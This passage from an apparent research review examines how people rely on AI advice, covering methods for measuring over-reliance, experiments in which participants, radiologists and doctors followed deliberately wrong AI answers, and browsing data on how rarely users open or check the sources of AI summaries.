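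The ideal decision-maker follows the tool in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent, so Ana and Ben both over-rely on it. To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues work out how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the tool as often as Ana and Ben do. With only three overrides, she would use them all where the tool is wrong and get 93 right. The reliance loss is the difference between 98 and 93, or 5 decisions. Any further shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting and rejecting the wrong recommendations. Ana has none, and Ben loses 6 decisions this way. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 8 here.

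Suppose a third official, Chloe, overrides the tool in 8 disagreements, the ideal number, but picks them at random. On average she gets about 87 right, the same as Ben.

| Official | Overrides | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, all where the tool is wrong | 93 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 0 |
| Ben | 3, all where the tool is right | 87 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
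| Chloe | 8, at random | about 87 | 0 | about 11/8 = 1.38 |

Chloe needs a way to recognise the tool's mistakes. Telling her to trust it a little less would not help, because she already follows it at the ideal rate.

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system. The team suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that participants did follow the system too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on.

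*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives another reason to measure following right advice and overriding wrong advice separately. Adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions, which combines the two, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of trials with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations made people follow the advice more, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice, so the rise in the combined score could be mistaken for better judgement.

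The weak point of Guo and colleagues' method is the benchmark, which depends on how much a person can learn from the files. If nothing in them indicates whether the official or the tool is right, the ideal official should never override a tool that is usually better than she is. In that case, the benchmark falls to 90, and Ana's 93 was luck. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the benchmark. For the upper end, they assume every outcome could be known from the file. For the lower end, they group similar cases and estimate what a person could learn from each group.

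Their method also assumes that the person has her own answer and chooses between it and the tool's. But the manager may have no view about the three suppliers until she reads the report. In that case, she could easily be delegating the decision without any disagreement to count.

### Changing the output at random

The most direct test of delegation in effect is still to replace the tool's output with an equally defensible one and see whether the decision changes. An official's first decision on a claim would influence a second decision on the same claim, so a researcher can instead randomly assign different versions of the output to different people.

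Suppose 200 officials decide the arthritis claim from a one-page summary. A researcher randomly gives half of them a summary that includes the claimant's diary and the other half an equally accurate one that includes the employer's letter instead. If 80 of the 100 who see the diary award the benefit and 30 of the 100 who see the letter do, the difference is 50 percentage points. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in other respects, apart from sampling error, so the researcher can estimate that at least half the officials would have decided differently with the other summary. The true share would be higher if some officials would award the benefit only after seeing the letter, because they would cancel out others who would award it only after seeing the diary.

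The same design works for a bare recommendation. If half the officials see "award" and half see "refuse" on the same claim, a difference of 100 percentage points in their award rates would mean that the recommendation decided everything, and a difference near zero would suggest that it decided little. The design also works for numerical advice, without anyone having to write down a first estimate. If half of a group of managers see a forecast of 60 days and half see 80, and their average final estimates differ by 15 days, the average weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75, provided that both forecasts are about equally persuasive.

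Randomising the output can also measure the effect of omissions, which an override rate doesn't capture. If some managers are randomly given a report that mentions a warehouse fire and others get one that omits it, a difference between the two groups' choices shows the effect of the omission.

The alternative outputs must be ones the tool could plausibly have produced. Most officials will reject an absurd summary, which shows only that they can spot nonsense. The claims must also be borderline enough that the summary could change the decision. A large difference in decisions does not show that officials were careless, so the test measures delegation but not what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

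A public office could hardly decide real claims using summaries it knew to be worse. It could instead run the test on closed files or use the variation that tools already produce. Since the same request can produce different summaries, the office could generate two for each claim, show the official one at random, and keep both. Where the two differ in substance, the office could compare decisions to see how much they depend on which summary the official sees. Claimants are already subject to this chance variation whenever an office runs a tool once, but nobody records its effect.

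### What a workplace would need to record

An ordinary workplace may record the recommendation and the final decision, which is enough for an override rate. The other measures need more.

| Measure | Unaided judgement | Correct answer | Control over the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | No | No | No |
| Weight of advice | Yes | No | No |
| Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios | Yes | Yes | No |
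| Guo and colleagues' two losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Randomised output | No | No | Yes |

The unaided judgement is usually missing because people tend to open the tool before they have formed one. An office could require officials to enter a provisional decision first, but this might change the behaviour it wants to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the tool's recommendation followed it at a rate closer to the ideal than those who saw it from the start, but they were slightly worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Alternatively, a second official could decide a random sample of claims without the tool. This does not change the first official's routine, but it shows only how often aided and unaided decisions differ on average,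 and some of that difference will be ordinary disagreement between two people.

The correct answer is often harder to get. Schemmer and colleagues knew which hotel reviews were fake because crowd-workers had written the fake ones for an earlier dataset. But a manager who rejects supplier B may never find out whether it would have failed, and an office may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the claimant appeals. Guo and colleagues' measure also requires someone to put a value on each kind of mistake. Ana, Ben and Chloe's scores treat a wrongful refusal and a wrongful award as equally bad, though the claimant with arthritis would probably think the refusal is worse.

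## How often do people follow advice that is wrong?

In recent experiments with chatbots, people who asked for an answer and got a wrong one usually adopted it. Researchers plant the errors in such experiments because offices rarely find out which advice was bad. They set a task with a known answer, decide which advice will be wrong, and count how often people repeat it. The rate in ordinary use is harder to estimate because the researchers also choose how frequent the errors are and how difficult they are to spot.

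### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave tested their theory of cognitive surrender in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

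In Study 1, 121 people worked through seven puzzles alone. Another 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) built into the survey page and could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short, confident rationale either way.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer as their own 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

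The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how often the chatbot's wrong answers caused mistakes. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves, so some who followed it would have given it anyway. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, including the 47 per cent on which participants never opened the chat. If the whole drop came from the other 53 per cent, a rough estimate is that the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations in which it was wrong. The same calculation for right answers gives a gain of about 46 in 100.

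This assumes that having the chatbot available did not change how people handled the puzzles they tried without consulting it. That seems reasonable, since participants in the later studies who hardly used it did about as well as people without it. So participants gave the chatbot's wrong answer in four out of five consultations, but the chatbot changed the outcome in perhaps one out of four.

Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not measurably less confident, so participants apparently did not notice how unreliable it was.

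People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, with about three and a half times the odds for each additional standard deviation of trust. In Study 1, people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong answers, but in Study 2 scores on the test did not predict whether people followed the chatbot. Being quick at reasoning may therefore protect people less than Study 1 suggests.

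### Deadlines, payment and feedback

In Study 2, nearly half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which Shaw and Nave used to measure unaided accuracy. The deadline cut that accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent but did not make people use the chatbot more often. Under the deadline, participants who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3 per cent of the time when its answer was right, more than double the unaided rate, but only 12.1 per cent of the time when its answer was wrong.

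In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They overrode 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants overrode 20.0 per cent.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
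| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no deadline | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Without payment and feedback, they did this poorly, and under the deadline they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though that difference could be due to chance. With payment and feedback, they followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so they were judging the answers better rather than just trusting the chatbot less.

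Study 3 introduced payment and feedback together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Feedback probably mattered, because someone who has just learned that the chatbot got one puzzle wrong has good reason to check the next. A purchasing manager rarely gets feedback like this.

The override rate also overstates the improvement. With payment and feedback, people rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but their unaided accuracy rose too, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent. Wrong answers therefore put people about 12 points below their unaided accuracy without payment and feedback, and about 19 points below it with them. The comparison is imprecise because each participant solved only one puzzle unaided, but it gives no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

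### Giving up "I don't know"

Anyone can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle with a little care, but people also ask AI tools questions they have no way of working out. The best response to these may be to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit not knowing when an AI answer is available.

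Researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who all got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that few people would have written about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

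In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6 per cent. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. The figures were then 44 and 3 per cent.

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of questions they got right fell from 28 to 10 per cent. If the model had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have got more questions wrong but just as many right. Since they got fewer right, some must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

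Some participants in Study 2 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. Both groups lost money on average, whereas declining all six questions would have lost them nothing. Those without AI got 33 per cent right and declined 21 per cent, so they were wrong on 46 per cent and lost an average of 1.3 cents a question. Those with AI got 17 per cent right and declined 2 per cent, so they were wrong on 81 per cent and lost an average of 6.4 cents a question.

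Participants in Study 2 read about the payments only once, at the start, and may have forgotten them. In Study 3, Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the terms beside every question. Payment then raised the share of questions that people declined to answer from 32 to 41 per cent without AI, and from 2 to 8 per cent with it. The team had predicted that AI would weaken this effect, but found no reliable difference between the two increases. Payment also reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the model from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. People with AI got 16 per cent right when money was at stake and 11 per cent when it was not, while those without AI did about equally well either way. Payment seems to have made people more willing to choose their own answer over the model's, but only slightly more willing to admit that they didn't have an answer.

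In Study 4, the model's answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results. People who saw it declined 1 per cent of the questions when nothing was at stake and 7 per cent when money was, compared with 35 and 39 per cent for people who saw no advice. The effect therefore occurs even when people do not choose to consult a tool. This partly answers the complaint by Ganapini and colleagues that research on cognitive surrender covers only people who choose to ask.

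The advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who stopped saying "I don't know" cannot have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool. But participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the tool would get wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to answer film questions correctly has a good reason to give an answer instead of saying "I don't know", and this expectation is becoming more accurate. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None correctly answered the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. Under Study 2's rules, a participant who copied five right answers and one wrong one would have gained 40 cents.

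The participants who abandoned their own correct answer are harder to defend. Their memory of the film was some evidence against the model's answer, but they let a confident sentence outweigh it.

### Specialists and wrong advice

People answering film trivia have little knowledge against which to check a chatbot's answers. Specialists have training and often their own opinion, so they might resist bad advice better. Most of the evidence on specialists comes from medicine.

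The best-known experiment predates the use of chatbots in clinics. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had made up, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

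*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives results by radiologists' level of experience. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how many of these the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

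In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false markings "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

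Thirty readings per group are too few to confirm the apparently complete protection. The task may also explain part of the difference from the mammogram experiment. An expert can check a marking on a scan by looking at that spot to see whether the vessel bulges, but to check a BI-RADS category, which rates the whole image, she has to do the reading herself.

Experts seem to have more trouble when software misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The AI had marked nothing on these images, so the readers had no bad suggestion to disagree with. This is the omission error that Skitka measured in her flight simulator. The group was small and the researchers had deliberately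 included many AI errors, but these readers screen for cancer professionally.

Language models give doctors a conclusion and reasons in fluent prose. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

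The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group that worked without advice. Part of the gap between the doctors given good advice and those given bad advice may come from the good advice helping, and the trial doesn't show how much worse the doctors given bad advice did than they would have done unaided.

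Doctors may defer to AI much as they defer to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Ganapini and colleagues had predicted a similar result for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, arguing that cognitive surrender was ordinary deference under a new name. The experiment supports their argument, at least for doctors.

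In hiring, it can be hard even to define a wrong recommendation. Suppose a recruiter has to choose between two equally qualified candidates, one black and one white. Neither choice would be an identifiable mistake. But if a tool recommends the white candidate in 80 of 100 such pairs and recruiters usually agree, they discriminate, even though no single decision shows it. Experience in judging candidates would not necessarily help, because each recommendation is defensible on its own. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington. According to its subtitle, the experiment found that biased hiring recommendations "alter human decision making and limit human autonomy".

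### When people reject good advice

Research on computerised advice has also found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both algorithm aversion and automation bias.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper of that name, in which Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before deciding whether to rely on it or on a human forecaster. Those who saw the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less willing to use it, even when they also saw it outperform the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg and colleagues reported what looks like the reverse. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought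 it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The exception was professional forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

These results are compatible if people start out well disposed towards algorithms and turn against them after seeing them fail. Most of the chatbot experiments would then test appreciation, because participants never learned which answers were wrong. The exception is Shaw and Nave's Study 3, where participants saw the chatbot fail repeatedly. They overrode it more often when it was wrong, as the research on aversion would suggest, but they also followed it more often when it was right, which aversion doesn't explain.

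The chatbot results also seem to contradict the judge-advisor experiments, in which people moved only 39 per cent of the way towards advice on average. Part of the difference may be that people in those experiments anchored on their own first estimate. Shaw and Nave's figures cover only the puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot, and they may have asked mostly when they felt stuck.

Other trials suggest that people can fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors complex written cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Bean and colleagues at Oxford found that members of the public also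 gained little from chatbots that did well on the same medical questions by themselves.

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, so these people did not necessarily ignore good advice. A doctor who leaves out a symptom may get a worse answer than GPT-4 gave when it had the whole case. Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as one explanation. They also suggest that doctors stuck to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, which, unlike poor prompting, would count as under-reliance. They did not test any of these explanations.

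This trial is consistent with the one in Pakistan. Doctors who cannot easily tell good suggestions from bad ones would reject some good ones and accept some bad ones, which would explain both results.

### Are the error rates too high to be realistic?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' model was wrong nearly always. The doctors in Pakistan received wrong advice in three of six cases, and the radiologists in 12 of 40. Tools that people use at work are usually more accurate than these. Sánchez makes this point about the radiologists' experiment and adds that their readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez concludes that the experiment proves radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not show how large the effect is in routine screening.

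The objection is right about totals. If someone consults a tool 100 times and adopts 80 per cent of its wrong answers, she ends up with 40 wrong answers from a tool that is wrong half the time, but only 4 from one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave's own results look quite different at realistic error rates. If p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, people with access to it would be right on

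71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 31.5 + 39.5p per cent of puzzles.

If people kept using the chatbot in the same way, they would score above the unaided 45.8 per cent as long as it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles. If it was right on 90 per cent, they would score about 67 per cent, so people who follow too many wrong answers can still do much better with the tool than without it.

A high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the share of wrong answers that people adopt. If anything, people who keep meeting errors have more reason to be careful. Skitka's participants followed most of their aid's wrong directives even though these were rare. Shaw and Nave's participants did not become measurably less confident when they got more wrong answers, which suggests that without feedback people barely notice how often a tool fails. None of these experiments varied the error rate while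 keeping the questions the same, which would be the best test.

Which errors a study uses probably matters more than how many. Shaw and Nave used wrong answers designed to be tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues used details that hardly anyone remembers. A tool in daily use also makes absurd mistakes, which people catch at once, so people should follow less than 80 per cent of its errors overall. The exact share depends on how many of the errors are plausible, and language models are good at producing plausible errors.

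Some tools in real use are also worse than the ones in the experiments. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out the overall rate of false alarms.

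Other tools have done well in large trials under ordinary conditions. A Swedish trial of breast screening randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups, so the readers do not seem to have found more cancers just by accepting everything the software flagged. The trial did not measure how often they followed the software when it was wrong, but any errors they copied did not outweigh the benefit.

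This result may not carry over to language models. Sánchez suggests that AI support works in screening because a radiologist can easily check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the purchasing manager's case, because she would have to repeat much of the research to find out whether a report has ranked her three suppliers correctly.

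## Do people check the output before they act on it?

The purchasing manager could catch some of the errors in her report by opening its links, but browsing records suggest that she probably won't. These records are much less useful for telling whether people check in other ways, and most of the evidence on that comes from surveys and from small studies of academics.

### How often people open a source

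The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, they made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18 per cent of their searches produced an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's software and shown above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

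The summaries may not have caused these differences. Google produces them more often for long queries and questions, and people who ask questions may be more likely to stop after getting an answer anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits. For queries that were not phrased as questions or sentences, a summary was still associated with about half the odds of a click on a result and about 60 per cent higher odds of ending the session. For queries that began with a question word, the odds of ending the session were only 18 to 31 per cent higher, depending on whether the query also contained a noun and a verb. The raw gap between 16 and 26 per cent therefore probably exaggerates the effect of a summary on someone with a question like the manager's.

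The method probably also missed some clicks. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier report on the same data, the team reran every search in April to see whether it produced a summary and which pages it linked to. A click counted only if the next address the person visited matched a link on the April page, and the team collected only the first three sources for each summary. Search results change, so some people will have clicked on links that were gone by April. "Ending a session" meant leaving the browser for five seconds or more, which would include a manager who switched to a spreadsheet to check the answer against her own figures.

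*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses Comscore's records of desktop browsing by American households from October 2024 to July 2025. In these records, 31.1 per cent of Google queries led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions. Over the ten months, 74.4 per cent of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to another site from it. The figure for Google was 9.6 per cent.

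The 5.4 per cent figure is for whole ChatGPT sessions, each of which may contain a dozen questions, so the share of questions that lead to a click is lower. But in some sessions ChatGPT answered without searching the web, which usually leaves no sources to open, and the records do not show how many. If only one session in five involved a web search, and all the visits to other sites came from those sessions, 27 per cent of the sessions with a search would have led to another site, which is close to the Google figure.

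People rarely opened sources even before AI summaries existed. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged a month of activity on the English Wikipedia and found that readers clicked on a reference in 0.29 per cent of page views (0.56 per cent on desktop and 0.13 per cent on phones). According to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, more than 35 million reference links drew about 14 million clicks in a month, so the average link got about one click every two and a half months.

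By that standard, 1 per cent is quite high. But some of Wikipedia's volunteer editors open the references and correct the article for later readers. A research report usually goes to one person, and if she doesn't open its sources, probably nobody will.

Piccardi also found that readers clicked references more often on short pages and on lower-quality pages. This suggests that they open references more often to find information the article lacks than to check what it contains. If people treat AI summaries the same way, they will click references least when an answer looks complete, whether or not it is.

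### What people say they do

People say they click far more often than these records suggest. In a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in six countries, about a third said they always or often click through to the sources of AI answers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a British survey by Ipsos in which 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 per cent for AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search. Reeves writes for AOP, the publishers' body behind the survey, whose members depend on people clicking.

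| Data | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | A click on a source in Google's AI summary | Visits to pages with a summary | 1% |
| Shi, Gu and Zhu | At least one visit to an outside site | ChatGPT sessions | 5.4% |
| Piccardi | A click on a reference | Wikipedia page views | 0.29% |
| Reuters Institute | Saying that one always or often clicks | People | About 33% |
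| Reeves | Saying that one would click on a media link | ChatGPT users | 26% |

Part of the gap arises because one figure is based on people and the other on visits. About 520 members of Pew's panel saw at least one AI summary during the month, and together they made some 12,600 searches that produced one, or roughly 24 each. Suppose 100 people each see 25 summaries in a month and open a source from 1 per cent of those 2,500 summaries. That makes 25 clicks. If each click comes from a different person, a quarter of the group has opened a source that month, even though nobody opened one from the other 99 per cent of summaries.

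This cannot explain the answers to the Reuters Institute's question, because that question was about clicking always or often. If a third of those 100 people opened a source for one summary in five, they would click about 165 times, or in 6.6 per cent of visits. Pew's method may have missed some clicks, and some respondents may have been thinking of clicks on ordinary results. The Reuters Institute also surveyed five countries besides the United States. But people probably also overestimate how often they click, or describe what they think they should do.

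The Ipsos figures cover only people's intentions to click on media links, so a ChatGPT user who always opens government pages but never newspapers would count as someone who does not click. Reeves reports that an AI Overview lowers people's stated likelihood of clicking by 18 per cent. In Pew's browsing data, the click rate on ordinary results was 47 per cent lower on pages with a summary, although some of that difference reflects the kind of query.

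### Why a click is not a check

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to tools that an organisation offers to its customers or staff, such as an airline's service chatbot. They separate three things that researchers often conflate: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, because a person can look for an error and fail to find it.

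A click on a link is at most an attempt to check the output, and users often click for other reasons. Shi, Gu and Zhu found that software and online-tool sites received a larger share of visits from ChatGPT than from Google, and many of those visitors presumably wanted to use the tool. Even a successful check may cover very little. Suppose the manager opens the page that her report cites for supplier B's safety certificate, finds the certificate and closes the page. She has verified a true claim but missed the warehouse fire described three paragraphs further down.

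People who do not click through to a source are not necessarily being careless. An official deciding a benefit claim may compare the summary with the claimant's file on her desk, which leaves no record in the browser. A manager may phone the supplier. Someone who asks how to spell "accommodate" can see that the answer is right, and for many small questions a check may not be worth the time it takes.

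Researchers rarely have a direct record of whether people check AI output. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI to complete a task. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. The others mostly infer whether people checked the answer from whether they followed it. Studies of organisation-backed tools in real use are even rarer, and Blanchard and colleagues conclude that nobody has established whether such tools make people check less than they would with an ordinary search.

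### How researchers check

Academics ought to be among the more careful users, since checking sources is part of their job. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 of them over video calls. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while using a language model for research they already planned to do. The team did not tell them beforehand that it was interested in checking.

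Nine of the 16 said that they did not trust language models. How much they checked depended heavily on the task. Those looking for literature usually followed the links or searched for the papers elsewhere. Those summarising a paper they already knew checked selected points, while those summarising an unfamiliar paper often accepted the summary as it was. Checking would be most useful for unfamiliar papers, because a reader who already knows a paper can spot many errors from memory.

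Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a thesis, an article or a dataset. That may be efficient, since much of what a researcher reads never ends up in a publication. But an unchecked answer can influence which papers the researcher looks for next, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the check may never happen. Another six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that the model had confused GPT-4 with GPT-4V, a version that can process images, but decided the error didn't matter for her purpose.

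Attempts to check often failed. One participant asked for sources three times and received invented references in a proper academic format, along with the same two links each time. Another rejected a paper because Consensus, a search tool for research, wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Several searched the original document for the tool's wording, but the tool had paraphrased the text. One got around this by searching for "mind perception" when "mind perception theory" gave no results. A finance student who distrusted the chatbot's arithmetic did the most rigorous check, recalculating the example in a programming environment.

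These 16 people may well have been more careful than usual because a researcher was watching. The method also picks up deliberate decisions better than habits, because people may mention a check they considered and skipped but won't mention one that never occurred to them. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see most of these quick decisions.

Peer reviewers' formal job is to scrutinise manuscripts for journals and conferences. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 about the citations in manuscripts. Although manuscripts are not AI outputs, authors increasingly use AI to write them, and checking their citations is the same task as checking those in an AI-generated research report. The interviewees checked only some citations. One said a paper might have a hundred,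 of which three to five really mattered. Another regarded checking the literature as mainly the author's responsibility.

In the survey, 87.7 per cent said lack of time was an obstacle, and 63.1 per cent had difficulty finding the relevant statement in the cited source. Just under half mentioned mental effort, 43.3 per cent mentioned unfamiliarity with the subject, and 40.4 per cent mentioned restricted access to the papers. Only about 3 or 4 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care about citations more than most.

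People who skip the sources of an AI report are doing what many scholars already did with each other's work. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate by Simkin and colleagues that 80 per cent of authors had not read the full text of papers they cited.

Software can force people to stop before they accept an output, but getting them to check it is harder. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a tool for systematic literature reviews, which follow a documented method for finding and selecting research. The tool drafts search terms and writes a report, but the user has to approve the search, choose the papers and validate the result. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes, then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

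When people rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5, 34.9 per cent chose 4 or 5, the same share chose 3, and 30.2 per cent chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept the output unchecked, but a trust rating from people with no real review at stake is weak evidence of what they would do. They make a stronger argument about the design, which lets a user pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation. A complete record of approvals would therefore not show that anyone had compared the report with the papers.

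### What people do instead

People who do not compare an answer with its source often judge it by whether it sounds right. One academic in the think-aloud study admitted accepting answers on an unfamiliar subject if they seemed plausible, and a peer reviewer told Fang and colleagues that he did not check related work that looked reasonable. Familiar names and neatly formatted references reassured some of the academics. Others assumed a response was relevant because its opening paragraph repeated their request, and only later noticed that the rest was about something else. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this the illusion of relevance.

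Plausibility is a reasonable test for catching absurd mistakes, but it cannot reveal an omission such as the claimant's missing diary.

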